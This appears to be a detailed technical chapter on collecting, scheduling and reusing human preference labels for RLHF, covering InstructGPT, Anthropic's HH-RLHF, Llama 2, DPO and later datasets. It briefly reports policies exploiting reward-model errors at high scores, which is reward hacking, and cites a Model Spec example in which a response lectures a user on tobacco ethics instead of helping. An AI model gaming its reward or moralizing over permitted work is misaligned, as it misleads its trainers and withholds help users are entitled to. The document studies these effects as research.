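Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to the largest GPT-3 model's 85% of the time (±3 points). They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts came from customers who had supplied none of the training data, but the main evaluation used the same team of labelers whose rankings had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of overlap perilous.

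To check whether InstructGPT suited only the labelers who had trained it, OpenAI hired a separate group from the same vendors. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did.

Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and held-out labelers 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The paper does not state how many options labelers chose between, but it compares these rates with the 73% agreement among researchers choosing between two summaries in 2020, so the rates presumably also refer to pairs. If so, agreement corrected for chance is 0.45 for the training labelers and 0.55 for the held-out ones.

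Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, by a margin too large to be easily explained by chance. The paper offers no explanation. The held-out labelers may have judged easier pairs, or they may have joined after the guidelines had settled down. The screening tests measured agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, so they could have worked as intended without making labelers agree more with one another. Still, these figures are not evidence that a high agreement rate requires screening.

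In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the labels from four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen labelers with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9 points) and those of familiar labelers, whose labels they had been trained on, with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for unseen labelers as for familiar ones. Their accuracy on familiar labelers was about the same as the rate at which one labeler agreed with another.

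Both tests are good evidence that the reward model had not simply learned the habits of particular individuals. But they could not detect a preference shared by nearly everyone who does this kind of work. If freelancers on these platforms tend to like long or cautious answers, the held-out freelancers will like them too, and the shared bias will look like success. The labelers in the five groups had also passed the same screening tests and asked questions in the same chat room. A test of wider appeal would need judges from outside the labeling business, such as the customers who wrote the prompts.

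Companies already commonly tuned models with human data for their own products, according to a footnote in the paper, but InstructGPT was meant to be useful to many customers with different purposes. The researchers didn't claim that the model had learned human preferences in general. The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" lists the labelers first and the researchers second, because the researchers wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases.

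Customers also influenced the training, because their prompts determined which tasks the model practiced. They were an unusual group, since for most of the project people could use OpenAI's models only through a waitlist, and the first names on it came from OpenAI's employees. A customer and its users may also want different things. A company might want a chatbot that keeps people talking as long as possible, while those people would prefer a quick answer.

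Labelers never met the people who wrote the prompts, so they had to infer what each person wanted, and they skipped a prompt if the intent was very unclear. A high agreement rate could mean that two labelers understood a request correctly or that they misunderstood it in the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons to save money, which made disagreement harder to see. When labelers differ on more than a quarter of comparisons, some of the differences are mistakes and others are real conflicts of value, but neither shows up when a comparison has only one label. The researchers suggest that a lab might want to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text affects that group. This would not have been easy with their own data, because most comparisons had only one judge and the survey of labelers' backgrounds was anonymous.

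The InstructGPT researchers also suggest training models that can represent the preferences of different groups, so that each group can choose its own. Someone would still have to decide which groups get a model, and a model that one group chooses can still affect everyone else.

### From labeling guidelines to the Model Spec

OpenAI published its evaluation guidelines, and Lambert (2023) credits them as a partial source for *Comparison Labeling Instructions*. Lambert's version is much shorter and narrower. Labelers choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses, defined as the one they personally find more useful. The instructions keep the idea of choosing the response one would prefer to receive, but omit the rules for resolving conflicts and have no separate rules for truthfulness or harm.

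Lambert's scale has no option for a tie. It runs from 1 (the first response is much better) to 8 (the second is much better), so a labeler who thinks two responses are equal must choose 4 or 5, which both mean a slight preference. InstructGPT's labelers could record a tie, and the researchers left ties out of the training data. With Lambert's scale, some near-random choices would enter the data as weak preferences unless the lab removed all the 4s and 5s.

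In May 2024, OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and draws partly on documentation the company already used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company intended to use it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and planned to explore how far models could learn from it directly. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* describes the trainers as data labelers and adds that OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in its current form.

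The draft addressed the problem that had made "potentially harmful" so hard to label. In its examples, the model should refuse a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, but answer a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for. Both requests call for much of the same information, so the judgment depends on the purpose the user gives. OpenAI acknowledges that people can misuse such answers and treats such misuse as a matter for its usage policies.

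The InstructGPT team postponed dealing with refusals, which later got their own section in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI intended a February 2025 revision to cover every reason it wants its models to refuse a request, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

The Spec resolves conflicts mainly by asking where an instruction came from. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. InstructGPT's labelers had no such ranking and instead weighed the qualities of each output.

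OpenAI wrote most of that version as direct instructions to the model and said it was training its models to align with the principles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) instead names people as the main audience, including employees, users, developers and policymakers. In that post, OpenAI describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and deliberately leaves out details of how it trains a particular behavior. The post does not mention labelers or AI trainers.

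Many of the Spec's examples would suit labelers well. They usually show a prompt with one response that follows the Spec and one that violates it. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the good response provides the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics of the business. Each example is in effect a comparison with an agreed answer, so it could serve as a gold question, although OpenAI does not report using the examples that way.

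On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to people's intentions, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance. The 2022 guidelines had similarly told labelers to use their best judgment when trade-offs became difficult.

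In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the difficult cases. This would be a serious weakness for labelers, because such examples would not have helped those who disagreed about the wedding dress summaries in 2020.

Responsibility for the policy is clearer than it was in 2022. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets its boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users give directions within those boundaries. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to teach them the values.

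It is unclear whether labelers now work from the Spec. OpenAI's clearest statement is still from 2024, when it said it intended them to. Its later statements about training models toward the Spec are consistent with labelers reading it, labelers following separate, more detailed instructions, or models making the judgments. The labels might provide more evidence, but Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* points out that complex contracts with data vendors often make preference data hard to disclose.

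## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2: new batches every week

Two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and Meta, collected human preference labels in weekly batches. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes about five weeks of this work at Anthropic. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches at Meta, with more than 1.4 million comparisons.

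### Labeling in conversation

Anthropic's workers asked the model for help, for instance with editing a document, and saw two responses to each message. They picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a second task, workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful response.

Workers who write their own requests know what they want, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a customer wanted. But workers who judge the responses to their own requests may reward a model for agreeing with them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, lists as an open question whether someone else should judge the responses. That is hard to arrange in a conversation, which can't continue until somebody has picked a response.

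For the Reddit summaries, OpenAI could prepare the outputs before the labelers started. Anthropic's model had to write each reply while the worker waited, so the company needed a model running whenever anyone was labeling. Nobody had to be at work while a policy trained, however. In one phase the model usually wrote 16 responses and showed only the one that a reward model scored highest, which slowed it down. Workers who earned a fixed amount per task pointed out the delay, and Anthropic raised their pay.

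### Workers chosen for their writing

Anthropic first invited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that these workers would also be good judges. They then added people from Upwork, for a total of about 30 regular workers, half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. These workers took on more work, and per-task pay encouraged them to keep conversations quick. Anthropic tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

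Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers decide, for the most part, what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. They were firmer about honesty. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The model has no internet access, so workers should never reward an answer of $317, but they should reward one that admits the lack of access and estimates a few hundred dollars. Workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked by trying the links.

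The researchers also used a shared chat channel to suggest what workers should try next. One suggestion was to ask the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, so that it would learn to contradict the user. InstructGPT's training data contained too few such questions.

On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and its workers picked the same response about 63% of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.26 after correction for chance. The chance-corrected score for OpenAI's summaries in 2020 was 0.54. Bai and colleagues call their result poor, though they suspect that the sample was harder than the rest of their data. Conversations on any topic are also a less uniform task than summaries.

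Anthropic's researchers did not use agreement to select workers, and they found that the usual checks didn't suit open conversations. When workers reviewed one another's choices, people who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the comparisons they made were harder. A lab that dismissed workers for low agreement could lose some of its best workers. Frequent model updates also kept changing how hard the comparisons were. Scale had faced a similar problem in 2019, when its gold questions stopped resembling the policy's outputs.

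### A weekly cycle called "online"

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three phases, each with a different source of responses.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant, trained without comparison labels | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several responses, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

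In the last phase, the researchers trained the best policy they could and put it into the chat interface. They then trained new reward models and policies on all the comparisons collected so far, and repeated the process. They often deployed several policies at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's outputs less varied. They also used comparisons between policies to measure progress.

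This phase produced about 4,400 comparisons a week, fewer than Scale had to deliver every hour in 2019. But an earlier reward model had shaped the outputs in 63% of all the helpfulness comparisons, compared with 37% of the comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 dataset.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic call their method "iterated online" training, to distinguish it from training on a "static" dataset that never grows. They acknowledge that this use of "online" is unusual, because the word normally means that one model keeps learning as data arrive, and they trained new models in every round. Their method is batched labeling, since no training run waited for labels or received new ones partway through. Stiennon and colleagues had called nearly the same arrangement "offline" in 2020, to distinguish it from training in which labels arrive during a run.

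Anthropic wanted new rounds because its reward models became unreliable at high scores, where there was little labeled data. To show this, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its outputs with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored the outputs higher than the second did, because the policy had begun to exploit errors particular to the first model.

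The KL penalty could do little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 points. A 0.1-point advantage raises a response's chance of being preferred by a person from 50% to only 52.5%. Anthropic therefore depended more on fresh labels than a lab with a strong penalty would.

### The same amount of data, with and without later rounds

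Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to a policy trained only on the earlier data. But the weekly policies had about 20% more training data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

Anthropic's researchers trained two policies with identical settings, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One policy used only comparisons from the initial assistant, while the other used about 15,000 from each of the three phases. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This suggests that labeling newer outputs helps, and it is better evidence than the 2020 project offered.

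The experiment is weaker evidence for a weekly schedule. A third of the mixed data came from the middle phase, which required one early reward model and no weekly updates. The experiment doesn't separate that phase's contribution from the last phase's, or compare weekly rounds with monthly ones. Bai and colleagues note that their workers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for that reason too. In the last phase, Upwork workers could also edit a response, and the software stored the edited version as the winner. This affected less than 10% of that phase's data.

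The weekly rounds also couldn't fix a gap in the harmfulness data. Workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from it, so the data rarely contained a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Without new harmfulness comparisons, the researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training. They advised other labs to have workers pick the better response instead.

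### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses, which came from two versions of the model with different settings for randomness. They had to choose one even if the two seemed tied, and then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Ouyang and colleagues had used rankings to get more pairs from each prompt, but Meta preferred single pairs so that it could collect a wider variety of prompts.

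Meta screened its annotators more strictly than Anthropic did. Candidates took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing, and then had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of 42 questions about sensitive topics and ranking answers. In a third test, they had to agree with Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions about response quality. Finally, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta graded those responses by hand.

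The batches grew almost every week, and so did the texts.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per response | Average tokens per response and preceding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 234 | 799 |

Touvron and colleagues explain that Meta kept adding annotators, who also became faster with practice. At the 2020 project's pace of about one comparison every two minutes, the first batch would take 185 hours, or five people working full time for a week. The last would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 200 people working full time for a week. Because the batches grew, the last three contain 45% of all the comparisons, so a large share of the labels judge responses from late versions of the model.

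To limit distribution shift, Meta gathered new preferences on the latest versions of its model before each new round of tuning. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without such labels. Meta also included the previous version in the next labeling round, so it could tell whether the new one was better without running a separate evaluation. It used the 14 batches to train five main versions with human feedback.

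*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report on chat models already in commercial use, gives more direct evidence that reward models go out of date. The researchers retrained the reward model as new batches arrived and tested it on batches it had not seen. A reward model trained on data up to November 18, 2024 scored only 0.619 and 0.546 on two sets of newer data. These figures appear to be accuracies, in which case guessing would score 0.5. Training on the newer data raised these scores substantially, while predictions for earlier batches improved little and did not get worse. Newer outputs may not be the only cause of the low scores, because the prompts or the labelers may also have changed between batches.

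Training on only the newest data caused a different problem at Meta. The third version of Llama 2's chat model learned from the second version's best outputs, as scored by the reward model, and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta solved the problem by adding the best outputs of all earlier versions. These were model outputs rather than comparison labels, but the result suggests that discarding old data whenever a new batch arrives can make a model worse.

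### Better models, closer choices

*LLAMA 2* reports in its appendix that the share of comparisons annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change to better models, which often gave annotators two equally good responses.

Anthropic had seen a similar trend. Its final reward model predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy for the initial assistant's responses, 70% for those from the middle phase and 67% for those from the weekly policies.

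Meta's helpfulness reward model shows how much the rating matters. Its accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons was as follows.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Suppose, as a rough guide, that one annotator picks the better response as often as the reward model predicts the annotator's choice. If annotators' errors are independent, the majority vote of five people is right about 95% of the time on pairs in the first row. On pairs in the last row, it takes about 300 people to reach the same reliability, so one label on such a pair is very weak evidence about which response is better.

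This may be too pessimistic, because people can notice real differences that a reward model misses. But people also don't always agree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their original choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases, with a margin of error of about 11 points. "Slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

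Later labels were less informative and also took more work. The average response was 63% longer in the last batch than in the first, and conversations grew longer too, partly because Meta asked for more exchanges.

Anthropic dealt with near-ties by discarding every comparison in which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference. Meta kept them and used the ratings to change the loss:

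loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))]

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference. In one version it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 for a near-tie and 2.13 for a "significantly better" choice, so training pushes the scores much further apart when the choice was "significantly better".

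In Meta's test, this margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on near-ties barely changed, going from 54.5% to 54.3%, because the ratings couldn't add information to unclear choices. Discarding doubtful labels isn't obviously better, since Stiennon and colleagues found that it made their reward model worse.

Labeling near-ties can still be more useful than going back to older, more uneven outputs. A reward model learns little from another example of an easy choice it already predicts, while a close pair at least contains text that the current policy writes. A lab can also get more useful comparisons by changing the prompts. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and gradually move to harder ones, where improved models could fail in new ways.

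A more recent approach concentrates human labeling where the reward model is weakest. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labeled some comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models labeled many more, guided by those human judgments. In each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had judged wrongly or with low confidence. People are probably unsure about some of those pairs too.

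### Booking labelers weeks ahead

A lab that wants a batch every week has to estimate how many labels it will need before it knows how its next model will behave. Vendors have a limited supply of good labelers, and Lambert compares how they allocate people to how AI labs schedule large computing jobs. Buyers have to reserve work on mathematics or programming weeks in advance. If their model is late, they can't always move the dates. New customers may have to wait, because vendors favor large budgets and well-known companies.

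The lab and the vendor then agree on detailed instructions, covering unusual cases and which qualities matter most. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with a delivery every week. The first weeks are a pilot in which both sides refine the instructions, and the lab expects to throw away a larger share of these early batches. Most of the data comes later, and the lab hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Llama 2's small first batches would also have limited how much data was wasted through early mistakes.

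A lab has to check the quality of the labels in each batch before accepting it. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. A low score on this test can result from careless labeling or from new outputs that are harder to judge, so someone still has to read a sample. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

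The lab also needs a working training process before the first delivery. Without one, it can't tell the vendor in time what to change in the next batch. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 talk, Lambert says the data industry has become far more complex, and vendors now also help build environments in which models practice tasks. He still advises teams to have a robust training recipe before they buy even simple preference data.

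A weekly schedule leaves little time for training. If labelers work without a break and training takes a week, they label the fourth batch while the lab is still training on the third, so the newest model they can judge was trained on data up to the second batch. The lab can avoid this delay by pausing the labeling, but it may have to pay for idle labelers or may lose them to another customer. If it keeps several earlier policies available, as Anthropic did, labelers at least have something to judge when the newest one isn't ready.

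A team that falls further behind still receives its weekly deliveries. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks of a contract without clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons on models they don't trust. Labels tend to go stale if a team can't use them promptly, and Lambert thinks labs have likely spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

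## Public preference datasets: using old comparisons in new training runs

Comparison labels can also remain useful for years outside the lab that paid for them. OpenAI released its comparisons of Reddit summaries, and Anthropic released its helpful and harmless dialogues, usually called HH-RLHF. Other researchers have since trained on both datasets, and some were still using Anthropic's in 2026. But each label records one person's choice between two particular texts under one set of instructions. It becomes less useful if newer models write differently or if people come to want something else from a model. Later users also train on any mistakes the labelers made.

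### Training on stored pairs without a reward model

To train a policy on a released dataset, a group usually had to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips both steps.

Their method, DPO, has the same goal as ordinary RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For any reward r, the policy that best meets this goal is

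π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward that a policy implies:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. The result is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

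loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Here x is the prompt, A is the output the labeler chose and B is the one the labeler rejected. As in the KL penalty, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability.

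Suppose the labeler chose summary A of the beach post over summary B, and β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write A and a fifth as likely to write B, the logarithms are 3.00 and −1.61. Their difference times 0.1 is 0.46, σ(0.46) is about 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49.

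The policy has now shifted the odds between A and B by a factor of 100. To reach the 73% of the earlier reward model example, it would have to shift them by a factor of about 22,000. This requires only a small change to each token's probability, because the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each summary has 40 tokens, the policy could do it by making every token of A about 13% more likely and every token of B about 12% less likely.

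The loss depends only on the difference, so it would also be 0.49 if A had become half as likely as before and B one two-hundredth as likely. Training would look equally successful, but the policy would now write both summaries less often and instead write text that no labeler had judged.

DPO made fixed datasets more useful because it made training a policy much like fitting a reward model. A program adjusts one model using stored pairs and generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets rather than gather new preferences. DPO on a released dataset is the strictest form of single-batch labeling, because the policy gets no feedback on the text it currently writes. An ordinary reward model does score new outputs, though its scores may be unreliable.

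### The released labels in other hands

Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO on both datasets. For summaries, they used OpenAI's comparisons to train a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that already imitated human-written summaries. OpenAI's labelers had judged the outputs of a different but similarly trained model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO policy's summaries beat the human-written references 61% of the time. A policy trained on the same labels with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did so 57% of the time. When people compared the two policies' summaries, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

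Anthropic's dialogues were harder to reuse, because DPO works best with a reference model close to the source of the pairs, and the researchers didn't have the model that had written the responses. As a substitute, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to imitate the chosen responses, and started DPO from there. Of the computationally efficient methods they tried, only DPO produced better responses than the ones Anthropic's workers had chosen, with GPT-4 again used as the evaluator.

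So the labels were still useful after the projects and models they came from were gone. Neither experiment included a policy trained on new labels, so we can't tell how much value the old ones had lost.

*SEAL* (2024) classified both responses in all 160,800 of the dataset's training pairs and rated 78% of the chosen responses and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful. It rated 94% of the chosen responses and 90% of the rejected ones as harmless, and refusals were equally common in both groups. A label in this dataset often records a small difference, and a chosen response is not necessarily good. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version that dropped about 5% of roughly 76,000 training pairs. Two-thirds of the dropped pairs were vague, meaning that the responses were about equally good and even a person would have trouble choosing.

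By 2025, other datasets had become more common for DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five datasets that appear often in research papers and on data-sharing sites, and the five don't include OpenAI's summaries or Anthropic's dialogues.

### Mistakes that stay in the data

Anthropic's pairs are still useful for studying the effects of wrong labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the whole training set without hiring new labelers. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar conversations in the dataset. They showed these to a language model one at a time, each with its label, and measured how much each one changed the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice in the original pair. They flagged a label as suspect if similar examples greatly lowered its probability, or if the model gave it a very low probability before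 seeing any examples.

They flagged the most extreme 5.3% of pairs and gave each to Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the flagged label wrong 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for pairs picked at random. In some cases, the labeler had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

These percentages are only a rough guide to human error. When the researchers gave pairs from the test set to three models, all three agreed on just 48% of them. A model may also mark a choice as a mistake when the worker was applying a different standard. Anthropic had largely let workers decide what counted as harm, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) points out that the harmlessness task required them to consider harm alone. A worker who followed that rule could easily disagree with a 2026 model that also considers whether the answer is useful.

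Stricter rating instructions don't remove the problem. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, defined each rating from 0 to 4 in writing, and a 4 for helpfulness meant the response was completely in the spirit of the request. Song and colleagues still found top-rated responses with invented citations, wrong dates and formatting that didn't follow the prompt's instructions.

In DPO training, correct labels on similar conversations can counteract such mistakes. Late in a single pass through Anthropic's data, a policy based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B ranked the chosen response higher in 71% of clean pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had judged mislabeled. It had learned the opposite of the label on most of those pairs, even though DPO's loss corrects the policy most strongly where its ranking disagrees with the label.

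Cleaning the data helped only a little. When the researchers reversed or deleted the wrong labels and trained again, accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, though they ran each version in full only once. On 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed, the best cleaned version gained 3.5 percentage points, or five pairs.

Correct labels can outweigh a mistake only if most labelers don't make it. Scale's labelers repeatedly rewarded copied sentences in 2019, and Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. An audit that looks for labels inconsistent with neighboring ones would probably miss these errors, because the neighboring labels share them. Such errors are the most likely to pass from an old dataset into a new model.

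Wrong labels also do more damage in a test set, where averaging doesn't reduce their effect. Song and colleagues found 191 wrong labels in the test portion of Anthropic's data. Three newer models' choices differed from the recorded ones on 73% to 83% of these comparisons, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. Language models may share some preferences with the model that found the errors, but a lab that used this test to choose its next model would probably be penalizing some better answers.

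### A newer dataset and its fixed guidelines

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticize Anthropic's dataset for its weak models, simple prompts and limited checks on workers. Their own dataset, also from NVIDIA, has 40,476 comparisons of responses by 17 models. More than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the labelers for general, scientific and programming questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Labelers needed a relevant degree for the scientific questions and software engineering work experience for the programming ones.

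Three to five people judged each comparison independently on a scale from −3 to 3 and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use a language model. NVIDIA discarded a comparison if anyone had marked both responses as invalid. Otherwise, it took the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them if they were within 2 points of each other, and discarded the comparison if they were not.

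Agreement among the labelers was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and where larger differences between ratings lower the score more. NVIDIA calculated this figure after removing outlying ratings and the most disputed comparisons. It looks far better than the agreement rates from earlier projects in 2020 and 2022, which were calculated without such filtering.

NVIDIA also planned for others to reuse its dataset, releasing it under the CC BY 4.0 license, which allows commercial use with credit. To offer this license, the company replaced ChatGPT's side of the recorded conversations with text from other models and made an agreement with the French lab Mistral to release responses from two Mistral models. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can limit commercial use of datasets labeled by GPT-4, so a company may be unable to use such a dataset even if every label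 is correct.

HelpSteer3-Preference has over four times as much data as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, but training on all of it gave only slightly better results. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each dataset and tested how often it picked the better of two responses. The model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 68.6% on JudgeBench when trained on the 9,125 comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, and 78.5% and 68.9% when trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. The best scores, 82.4% and 73.7%, came from two separate reward models, each trained on only part of the newer dataset.

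The programming labels illustrate the problem with reusing comparisons for a different purpose. NVIDIA's guidelines told labelers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as the usual qualities. A reward model trained only on these labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, which test only correctness and where guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on the scientific questions scored 66.7% on the same section. The published scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the section probably has 42 pairs and the difference is about five of them. Still, the explanation Wang and colleagues suggest is plausible. The labelers considered comments and style as instructed, and people who maintain software do want comments, but the test measures only correctness.

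A lab in this position can't correct the labels, because they aren't wrong. It can add other labels that reward correctness, as Wang and colleagues propose, or collect new ones. It can at least read the guidelines and see where they differ from its own, which a user of Anthropic's harmlessness data can't do.

Changes in taste may matter even more than changes in written rules. Lambert describes preference tuning today as largely a matter of style, and contrasts an early model's one-sentence advice on sleeping better with a modern answer full of headings and lists. A label comparing two answers like the early one is of little use for deciding how many headings a modern answer should have.

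### Stored pairs against fresh ones

The 2019 experiment with GPT-2 found an advantage for fresh labels on summaries, but had too few runs to measure its size. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four datasets, including OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

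A large model was trained on the original human labels and then relabeled every stored pair, so people labeled nothing new. One policy trained directly on these pairs, with a loss closely related to DPO's. Another used the same loss but generated new pairs throughout training, and a smaller preference model chose the winner of each. That smaller model had learned only from the stored pairs, so both policies depended on the same judgments.

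At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the policy trained on fresh pairs was generally better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest on OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The old judgments still worked well when a model applied them to new outputs, but were less useful when the policy learned from the old outputs directly. However, the preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the stored pairs.

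Tang and colleagues then tested whether fresh pairs helped simply because they were more varied. They saved every pair from a run with fresh outputs, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. On most of the datasets, this policy was hardly better than one trained on the original stored pairs. The pairs apparently had to match the policy's outputs at that point in training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, however, which suggests that labels can arrive somewhat late.

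Even when a strong, fully trained policy wrote both responses in every pair, the new policy improved only slightly on its starting model. Pairs worked much better when at least one response came from the starting model. The researchers also found that the chosen responses became less likely during training, most of all with stored pairs, as in the earlier example, where the policy became less likely to write either beach summary.

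*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, used GPT-4o as the labeler and found that DPO worked better when some pairs included a response from the model being trained. The team also took the prompts from three older datasets, including HelpSteer2, and replaced both the responses and the labels. The old prompts were still useful, and the new versions outperformed the originals, although the test can't separate the effect of newer responses from that of a different labeler. Pairing old responses in new ways expanded one dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, but the resulting policy was no better on average.

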